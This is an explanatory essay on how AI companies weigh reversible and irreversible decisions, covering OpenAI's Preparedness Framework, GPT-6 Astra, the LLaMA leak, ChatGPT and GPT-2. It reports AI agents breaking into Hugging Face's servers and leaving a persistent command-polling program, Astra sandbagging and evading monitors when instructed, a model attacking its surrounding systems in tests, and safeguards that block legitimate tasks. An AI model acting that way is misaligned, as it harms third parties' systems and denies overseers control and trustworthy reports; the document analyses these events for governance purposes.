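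Control Room also acts only on models that OpenAI runs. In July, the agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Cutting off the model would have stopped it from writing new commands, but someone would still have had to find and delete the program.

### Which decisions could OpenAI reverse?

OpenAI could reverse all of its pauses, and it has resumed frontier training after each one, but Help Net Security reports that they caused significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI has also complained that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes OpenAI's proposed remedy, which would require all developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed capability limits. OpenAI did not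 specify the exact limits.

Letting a test continue is reversible only in the sense that staff can stop it the next day. OpenAI kept that option on June 27 and again on July 7, but it couldn't undo what the agents did before it stopped them. In terms of option-value theory, pausing keeps both choices open, while continuing does so only if nothing irreversible happens first.

This is easier to see in hindsight. The June alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, and a company that stopped work at every such alert might get very little done. OpenAI hasn't published how many of its alerts are false, so it's hard to judge how much work the new rule interrupts.

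The rule resembles Google's practice of rolling back first. It suits a training run better than it suited Fable 5, because pausing a run doesn't take a product away from customers who depend on it.

Cutting training off from the internet is reversible, and OpenAI intends the cutoff to last only until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Anthropic has also begun restricting internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. Either company could reconnect its models and disconnect them again if something went wrong, but it couldn't undo whatever the models had done to other people's systems while connected.

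## How do AI companies classify these decisions?

In their published safety rules, AI companies classify models mainly by how dangerous the models' abilities are. The companies give much less attention to whether they could undo a release. Two models with the same abilities can therefore fall into the same class even if the developer hosts one and publishes the weights of the other.

In 2026, OpenAI assigned GPT-6 Astra the highest danger level in its rules and released the model.

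### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It concentrates on severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It closely tracks a type of ability if the danger meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way for AI to cause the harm.
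2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for abilities closely related to the harm.
3. **Severe:** The harm could reach the level defined above.
4. **Net new:** People could not already cause the harm at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** The harm happens at once, or nobody can do anything practical to remedy it.

Three types of ability meet all five. They concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

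The fifth criterion comes closest to Bezos's distinction. It covers harms that are "immediately felt, or are inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate", so an immediately felt harm can qualify even if people can repair it afterwards.

| Hypothetical harm | Immediate? | Repairable? | Meets the fifth criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack stops a country's card payments for a week | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
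| An explosion at a chemical plant kills thousands | Yes | No | Yes |
| A skill slowly dies out and nobody can teach it again | No | No | Yes |
| Insurance fraud slowly rises, but insurers can recover the money | No | Yes | No |

The fifth criterion excludes roughly those harms that are both slow and repairable, since a company could deal with them after launch. The payments attack is reversible, but there is good reason to include it because it is not slow.

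The wording is less clear about deaths. Nobody can remedy a death, so on a literal reading any danger that could kill thousands meets the criterion. OpenAI may have meant measures that limit a harm after it starts, such as a vaccine, but it doesn't say so.

OpenAI used this reasoning when it made self-improvement a separate category in 2025. It worried that AI research might suddenly accelerate in a way that was hard to track and potentially irremediable. It dropped persuasion as a category at the same time. A commentary described earlier suggests that OpenAI saw the harms of persuasion as reversible, but the company wrote only that these harms did not fit its criteria, without saying which one they failed.

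### High and Critical models

For each type of ability, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
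| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or makes a new generation of model possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that OpenAI rates High needs strong security during development and, in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The most important decision therefore comes earlier for more dangerous models. This makes sense if an unreleased model can do lasting harm, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

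OpenAI left its rule for Critical models unfinished, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The rule was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

Sorting by ability also works only if the company judges ability correctly. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways of using it. The company still seriously misjudged a model in 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

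### Does it matter how OpenAI releases a model?

OpenAI has long recognised that it can't take back open weights. In a March 2024 comment on open-weight models to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, OpenAI (2024) explained why it had offered GPT-3 only through an API in 2020. It couldn't predict how people would use the model, and with an API it could change their access if the uses proved harmful. It acknowledged that it also wanted the revenue.

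The comment gives a later example of the advantage. OpenAI and Microsoft found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and disrupted their operations. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing.

Although this argument is about reversibility, OpenAI did not propose a separate class for irreversible releases. It recommended that developers assess any highly capable model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to create, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. It would not expect this for cheaper models, which it considered much less likely to be catastrophic, because the assessment might take a substantial part of a small developer's budget.

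Nobody can recall a cheap model's weights once they are released either, so the exemption depends on cheap models being fairly harmless. That assumption has weakened as distillation has given smaller models some of the abilities of larger ones.

OpenAI suggested two adjustments for open weights: developers should test what attackers could do by fine-tuning the model, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, and expect attackers to remove any safeguards outside the model. If a model would still be too dangerous, OpenAI thought strengthening society's defences first, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access, might make the release safer.

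The 2025 framework keeps the first of these adjustments. It also requires a new review when a change in how people can use a model makes the earlier assessment outdated. OpenAI's examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. The framework lists these together, even though OpenAI could stop offering fine-tuning or switch off a feature the next day but couldn't withdraw the weights.

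The difference matters more when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It may rely on monitoring that catches malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, and it may measure how quickly it fixes newly discovered jailbreaks. Both work only while OpenAI controls the model, so a High model might pass the review as a hosted product and fail it as an open-weight release. This is an inference from the rules, since OpenAI doesn't say it would reach different decisions.

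OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also remain more cautious than the other developer.

This follows the logic of marginal risk, but it does not distinguish between a rival's open weights and a rival's hosted model. A rival could withdraw a hosted model a week later, and OpenAI would then have relaxed its own safeguards in response to a danger that no longer existed.

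### Who decides?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision on a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, since under the framework the group explicitly can't "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

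| Question | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Consequence for an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Does it mention irreversibility? | Yes, when choosing which dangers to track | OpenAI doesn't mark the release itself as irreversible |
| Does it treat open weights differently? | Releasing weights can require a new review, and testers should try fine-tuning | The same High and Critical levels apply |
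| Who decides? | The chief executive or a chosen deputy, with advice | One person can approve an irreversible step |
| Can anyone override the decision? | The board can | Only before people download the weights |

The last row is the most important. The board's power to reverse decisions works well for a hosted model, because the board can have the model switched off. But if the board first discusses an open-weight release a week after launch, it can no longer stop the release. The framework lets the board intervene but doesn't require its approval before a release, even an irreversible one.

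Outsiders can't easily tell how well these checks work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In November, OpenAI wrote that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which leaves some doubt about which decisions the two groups see.

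### The test case of GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model for which OpenAI had to use the unfinished rule about Critical models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 6 | OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra |
| August 7 | It announces this and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security requirements |
| August 18 | Some Astra training and testing continues, but a significant number of jobs are still paused |
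| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | It designates Astra as Critical |
| September 3 | It releases Astra |

The evidence for the designation was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

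Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It found a way to run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI stopped only part of Astra's development, although the framework called for a halt. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause only for activities that did not meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards.

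OpenAI has a reasonable defence. On August 7 it had decided only that Astra might be Critical. The rule also requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so if the controls it announced that day were adequate, work that met them could continue.

But OpenAI had described a stricter practice in May. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about its legal duties, states that OpenAI had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they did. If it had done the same with Astra, the halt would have applied from August 7. OpenAI published its requirements for Critical cyber models on September 1, four days after restarting the large training run, although it may have settled them internally earlier.

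The rule is part of the problem. A company that must stop until it specifies a standard can resume as soon as it writes one, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the standard is high enough.

### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI argued that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for it to release Astra. The two dangers it considered were that criminals would misuse the model and that the model would take harmful actions nobody had authorised.

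| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% of tests | None |

The second test imitated the conditions that led to the Hugging Face intrusion and left out the safeguards that customers' versions have. The result is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

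The first result is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who made ten attempts would have this chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences. Classifiers check requests that the model doesn't refuse, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. The company can also ban an attacker after the first few attempts. The calculation still shows why refusals alone would not be enough.

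OpenAI also limited who could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers would get access first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version with stricter safeguards. The restriction depends on those safeguards, because a jailbreak might give an ordinary user some of the abilities that OpenAI meant to reserve for defenders.

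According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the stricter safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. It still makes sense to begin by blocking too much, because a customer can usually restart a task and OpenAI can loosen the safeguards later, as it intends to, but it can't take back a working attack that a criminal has saved.

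OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, describes a weaker part of the case. Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's because Astra is better at controlling what it writes and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

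This doesn't show that Astra would evade the monitors without being told to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But if a model is better at hiding misbehaviour, fewer flags are weaker evidence that it behaves well. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs methods that don't depend on the model's written reasoning.

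Astra is a hosted model, so OpenAI could shut off access if the safeguards failed. OpenAI could have based its case on this but did not. OpenAI's evidence would have been much less convincing for an open-weight release, because attackers could have removed the model's refusals and run it without classifiers or monitors.

### Has OpenAI rewritten its framework?

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI promised to revise its safety framework. It wanted the framework to cover training as well as release, and to better reflect the abilities of future models. Most of the existing framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

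The new version does not seem to have appeared by the end of November. On September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices. Its November 18 post describes safety reviews at three stages and mentions that the company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had therefore changed its practices without publishing a revised framework. It also designated Astra as Critical under rules it had expected to update before any model reached that level.

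OpenAI (2026) introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Both documents sort models into tiers by ability, and the newer one's description of its highest cyber tier is almost identical to the older one's Critical threshold.

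OpenAI adds that when it chooses safeguards, it considers how it will release the model. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, including interference in elections. OpenAI thinks monitoring for such manipulation after launch may work better than testing for it beforehand.

In effect, this treats manipulation as a problem to fix after launch. That may be the only practical approach, because testers can't easily reproduce an election campaign. But it works only if the company notices the manipulation before people vote.

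OpenAI's newest proposal, made on November 30, also sorts by ability. It calls for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety improves. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest thing to a model's IQ. Before passing the first limit, developers would have to show that they can monitor their systems well enough. OpenAI might struggle to meet this requirement with its own products, since Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

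### What other companies publish

Other large developers also classify these decisions mainly by a model's dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework both set capability thresholds. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 in a similar way. It also considered reversibility when assessing harm, because it was concerned about actions that "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later catastrophe, but that is different from asking whether Anthropic could undo a release.

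Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) starts from the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent. It also uses the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable", and OpenAI credits it as a partial source for the five criteria. Meta had published the weights of many models by then, but a company can take irremediable harm seriously and still conclude that a particular model is unlikely to cause any.

It is unclear whether Amazon's staff call a model release a one-way or two-way door when they decide to release a model, though Amazon is the company one would most expect to use those terms.

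It is also unclear how DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral weigh the permanence of publishing weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published worst-case tests, which could mean that they considered irreversibility carefully and judged the danger to be small, or that they treated publication as an ordinary product launch.

### Companies can change their own rules

Companies can reverse their safety policies much more easily than some of the releases those policies allow. In its 2024 comment to the NTIA, OpenAI wrote that it would not release a High or Critical risk model unless safeguards reduced the risk to Medium, and would not train a Critical risk model without the same reduction. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework removed the Medium level and required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. OpenAI presented this in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a stronger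 requirement with clearer guidance, but the new wording also gives the company more room for judgment than a fixed level did.

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

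One argument for this change is that a pause by one company may gain very little time if a competitor is about to build an equally dangerous model. Another is that a company should be able to correct a safety rule that turns out to be mistaken. But a pledge to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has most reason to drop it. If a company publishes a model's weights under a relaxed rule and later decides that the old rule was right, restoring the rule will not recall the weights.

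## What goes wrong when a decision is put in the wrong class?

A company that mistakes an irreversible decision for a reversible one may give too little thought to a launch it can't take back. The opposite mistake loses it time and perhaps the product. Bezos thought large companies mostly make the second mistake, because companies that make the first one fail while they are small. But Meta and OpenAI each took a step in the winter of 2022–23 that they couldn't undo, and both grew afterwards.

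### How LLaMA leaked

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts. It cited research papers that didn't exist and described the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut it down after three days of criticism, according to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024).

Meta was more careful with its next model, LLaMA. In *Introducing LLaMA* (February 24, 2023), Meta said it would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. It also prohibited commercial use to "prevent misuse". The people it approved could download the weights.

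On March 3, a week after Meta began taking applications, somebody posted a link to LLaMA's files on the forum 4chan, according to *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* (Computing). Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried the model, but copies kept spreading. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to restrict access "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

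Meta's application form controlled who received the first copies but not who received the next ones. Suppose Meta approved 500 people, and each had only a 1% chance of passing on the files or letting somebody else take them. The chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

With 100 people, it would still be 63%. Meta may not have been very selective either. The Decoder cites many Reddit comments saying that the company gave access without much questioning.

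A leaked copy was also useful to more people than earlier models would have been. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics processor. Meta saw this as a way to let more researchers study language models, but it also made a leaked copy easier for other people to use.

### What did Meta expect?

After the leak, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said the company still believed its strategy "allows us to balance responsibility and openness", according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta may have thought it could control the weights after handing them out, which would be a clear mistake about reversibility. Or it may have expected a leak sooner or later and judged that LLaMA wasn't dangerous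 enough for a leak to matter much.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley saw the leak as closer to carelessness. In a June 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, they called it predictable and wrote that Meta appeared not to have done "any meaningful risk assessment" (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked what the company had done to estimate the likelihood and consequences of the model reaching people Meta hadn't approved, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API or a restricted environment on its own servers.

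The last question identifies the reversible alternative, although an API would have ruled out research that needs the weights themselves.

The known harm at the time was modest. The senators mentioned users who had automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that its makers took down because it gave false answers. They worried more about future fraud and cybercrime. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the leak had produced the worst combination, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

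The leak also changed Meta's plans. Developers and researchers wanted the model so badly that they wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives, who began weekly calls about whether to open the next one. Some executives worried that Meta could never charge for a product after giving it away, or that somebody would use the model for hacking. Zuckerberg consulted people on all sides, then decided to publish Llama 2, which Meta released on July 18, 2023. Meta seems to have debated this irreversible step thoroughly for Llama 2, but not for the model that leaked.

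### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Its announcement, OpenAI (2022), called the product a "research preview", released to collect feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. The announcement also said that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, used too many words, guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking, and obeyed some harmful instructions. OpenAI planned regular updates to improve ChatGPT.

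All of these faults concern what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI could fix them on its own servers or switch the chatbot off, so the release was nearly reversible. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't discuss how other companies might respond if the product succeeded.

OpenAI's staff apparently didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed on the scale it did. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise it had launched. According to Business Insider, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote a year later that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

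These recollections may exaggerate the surprise, since an unexpected success makes a better story. But Sam Altman's posts on launch day, quoted by Willison (2025), support them. He called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release", though he also said that language interfaces were going to be a big deal.

By some estimates, ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported that Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into its Office software and the search engine Bing. Meta had no big plans for a consumer chatbot before the boom. After Meta released LLaMA in February, Zuckerberg quickly assembled a team from across the company to speed up work on generative AI.

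OpenAI could have withdrawn ChatGPT that January, but its rivals would still have known that 100 million people wanted such a product.

Anthropic made a different choice with its chatbot, Claude, holding it back until another company had released something comparable because it didn't want to add to the excitement about AI. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, described this decision in a paper she co-wrote in 2023, and she and her co-authors contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have spurred. Both chatbots were hosted and easy to withdraw, so the companies differed mainly in how much weight they gave to the effect on everyone else.

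The effect wasn't obviously bad. Competition gave people better and cheaper products sooner, though it also gave companies less time to make them safe. The race also didn't depend on OpenAI alone. If another company would have launched a popular chatbot six months later, ChatGPT brought the race forward by only six months. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's restraint delayed the race only until ChatGPT appeared.

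### Why companies miss one-way doors

A team preparing a launch knows its own product best, so it tends to ask whether it can fix or withdraw that product. OpenAI's list of faults is a good example. The team may never ask which actions by customers, criminals and competitors would continue after a withdrawal. A team can make this mistake without being reckless, because it probably has engineers who can restore an old version in minutes but nobody whose job is to predict how Google will react.

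Irreversible results can also come from many small steps. OpenAI had finished training ChatGPT's underlying model in early 2022, and it described ChatGPT as a "sibling" of InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed instructions, so adding a conversational format and a free website may have looked like a minor step. Meta approved LLaMA's users individually, and no single approval looked like publishing the model. If a company decides on each step quickly and separately, it may never decide whether to take all of them.

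Competition adds pressure to decide quickly. Forbes reported, in a passage quoted by Willison, that OpenAI had shelved its chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialised products. It returned to the chatbot in November, after those products had failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had become popular. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also saw commercial incentives behind LLaMA. After the model leaked, he wrote that Meta was using open access to distinguish itself, and he described a "race to the bottom" from maximum control of models to maximum diffusion.

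Competition can also make a company see delay as the irreversible choice. If executives believe that whoever launches first will keep the market forever, a month of review looks riskier than the launch. They are sometimes right, but Meta's disadvantage from starting late was less permanent than it must have seemed. LLaMA came out three months after ChatGPT, and Llama 3 had largely caught up with its closed rivals by mid-2024.

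### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

OpenAI had been much more cautious with an earlier model, GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a short text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead of the full model because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

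OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It recognised that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to gain time for a discussion about when AI researchers should publish their work. Over the next nine months, it released larger versions one at a time, an early example of a staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version OpenAI published |
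|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Before each step, OpenAI looked for misuse of the versions already available. It also gave larger versions to outside researchers who studied the risks. In one experiment at Cornell University, 72% of a group of readers judged a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for a real New York Times article. In a later comparison, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and text from the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

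By November, OpenAI had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anybody had used it that way. It warned that it couldn't know about every threat. It had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but didn't consider this good enough to rely on alone.

Critics objected from the first day. The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Some thought OpenAI wanted the publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to publish also advertises how good it is. Defenders thought the danger was real enough to justify caution. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, warned that such models could fill email and social media with plausible prose that nobody could filter out.

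In August 2019, two computer science graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full GPT-2, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. OpenAI had withheld its full model for about six months by then. Withholding it for another two and a half months probably achieved little, because the public already had a substitute.

### Was GPT-2 the opposite error?

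OpenAI was right that releasing GPT-2 was irreversible. It couldn't have recalled the weights, just as Meta couldn't recall LLaMA's. People often cite GPT-2 as a case of too much caution, but if OpenAI made a mistake, it was in judging how much harm the model could do. Releasing GPT-2 was like shredding an old bus ticket, which can't be undone but matters too little to need much deliberation.

It is much easier to call GPT-2 harmless now that far better models are freely available. In 2019, nobody had seen how the public would use a model like it. The staged release also let OpenAI learn without giving up much, since most researchers could work with the smaller versions in the meantime and OpenAI could have published the full model at any time. But some scientists waited nine months for the model they wanted to study, and if the public remembers a warning about a harmless model, it may take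 the next warning less seriously.

OpenAI's learning was also limited, because it had to guess how people would use a larger model from watching them use small ones. An organised group that had found a profitable use for GPT-2 would have had good reason to hide it.

### Did OpenAI need to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra seems at first to be a better example of too much caution. In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Unlike GPT-2, Astra is a line of hosted models, so OpenAI could release the new version and switch it off if it misbehaved, as Bezos would seem to recommend.

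But the new Astra can act as an agent, and switching an agent off doesn't undo what it has done. An agent asked to tidy a company's files might delete records that have no backup, send a confidential document to the wrong people, or break into another company's server because it's the quickest way to finish the task. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

Suppose customers give the model ten million tasks a day. In one task in 100,000 it exceeds its authority, and in a tenth of those cases nobody can repair the result. The model would then do permanent harm ten times a day:

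10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 = 10

If OpenAI took five days to notice and withdraw the model, as it did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, there would be 50 such cases. Most might be minor, such as someone losing old drafts, but a single attack on a hospital's systems could do more harm than all the others combined. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has published no measured rate for Astra.

Waiting also gave OpenAI time to try to correct the fault and repeat the tests, and it could still release the model later.

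On this evidence, the decision doesn't look misclassified, though it could still turn out to be. If the excesses in the tests were trivial, such as reading one file too many, OpenAI may have withheld a useful product for little benefit. It might also have been unusually nervous after spending the summer explaining its agents' break-ins. OpenAI was still holding the model back in mid-November, so customers who would have used it to find flaws in their own software had to make do with the older one.

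### Why companies are sometimes too cautious

Bezos observed at Amazon that large organisations tend to use the slow process for everything. Blame strengthens the habit, because the harm from a launch that goes wrong is visible and can be traced to the manager who approved it, while nobody learns which customers would have benefited from a good launch that she delayed.

People also confuse serious decisions with irreversible ones. A change to a chatbot's answers about medicine deserves testing, but if the company can correct it within an hour, a six-month review is probably too much. When a model has a frightening reputation, people may even treat a trial with 20 supervised users as if it were a full release.

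Some reviews ignore marginal risk, such as how much GPT-2 would add to the tools spammers already had. A company that asks only whether criminals could use its model will nearly always find that they could, and may conclude that every release is dangerous and irreversible.

Companies may also overlook what customers lose during a delay, as when customers spent 18 days without Fable 5. A review that starts as a precaution may continue because nobody has said what result would end it. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-2 by promising in February 2019 to discuss its policy again in six months.

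### Bad classification, bad luck and hindsight

Whether a company put a decision in the wrong class depends on what it knew, or could easily have found out, before it decided. A bad result doesn't prove that it did, because a company that accepts a 1% risk for good reasons will still be unlucky one time in 100. And a company that misclassifies a decision may suffer no harm.

It is hard to judge whether a company should have known that a decision was irreversible, because most accounts come from people who already knew the outcome. Three months after Meta's LLaMA model leaked, senators called the leak predictable. Computing described it as the first time that a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the public, so Meta had no close precedent. But it was already obvious that people can copy files. Meta had also given misuse as its reason for restricting access, so it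 had at least considered the danger.

ChatGPT's popularity was more plausibly a matter of luck. The people who knew the model best underestimated the number of users in its first week by at least a factor of ten. OpenAI could reasonably have missed the scale of the response, but it could still have held an hour's meeting to ask what rivals would do if the product became popular. The launch documents contain no sign that anyone asked this, although a company wouldn't necessarily mention it in a public announcement.

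| Decision | What the company could know beforehand | What happened | Most likely judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving LLaMA's weights to researchers | Any of them could copy the files | A leak within days, with little documented harm at first | Wrong class, followed by fairly good luck |
| Launching ChatGPT | OpenAI could withdraw the product, but not what rivals learned from its success | Huge demand and a race among rivals | Right about the product, incomplete about its effects |
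| Staging GPT-2 | Nobody can recall weights, and the danger was uncertain | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse | Right class, with the danger probably overestimated |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | OpenAI was still holding it back in November | No clear error |

A company can make these judgments more reliable by writing down its reasons before a launch. A note such as "we expect at most 100,000 users, and we could switch it off in an hour" takes five minutes to write. A year later, the company can use it to tell whether it misjudged how reversible the launch was or whether events were unusual.

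### When is a careful review worth its cost?

No company can give every decision the slow treatment, so it needs some way to choose. A simple rule is to use the heavy process when:

p × d × L > c

- p is the chance that the decision is irreversible.
- d is how much a careful review would cut the chance of disaster.
- L is the loss if the disaster happens.
- c is the cost of the review, including the cost of delay.

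The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the decision is irreversible, a review would cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the disaster would cost $10 billion, and the review would cost $5 million. The left side is then:

0.1 × 0.01 × $10,000,000,000 = $10,000,000

The company should do the review even though the decision is probably reversible, because the review costs $5 million and prevents an average loss of $10 million.

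In this rule, p has to cover the effects of a decision as well as the product. OpenAI could have withdrawn ChatGPT, so a team that considered only the product would have set p to almost zero and skipped the review. The rule also assumes that a company can correct a reversible mistake before it does serious damage. If an agent could do $10 billion of damage in its first hour, the company should count that loss in full, even if it can switch the agent off afterwards.

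The answer depends heavily on d:

| Cut in the chance of disaster (d) | Average loss prevented | Does a $5 million review pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | $20 million | Yes |
| 1 point | $10 million | Yes |
| 0.5 points | $5 million | It breaks even |
| 0.1 points | $1 million | No |

If the chance of disaster without a review is only 0.3%, even a perfect review would prevent an average loss of $3 million, and the company should not pay for one. This arithmetic is behind Bezos's complaint about slow companies.

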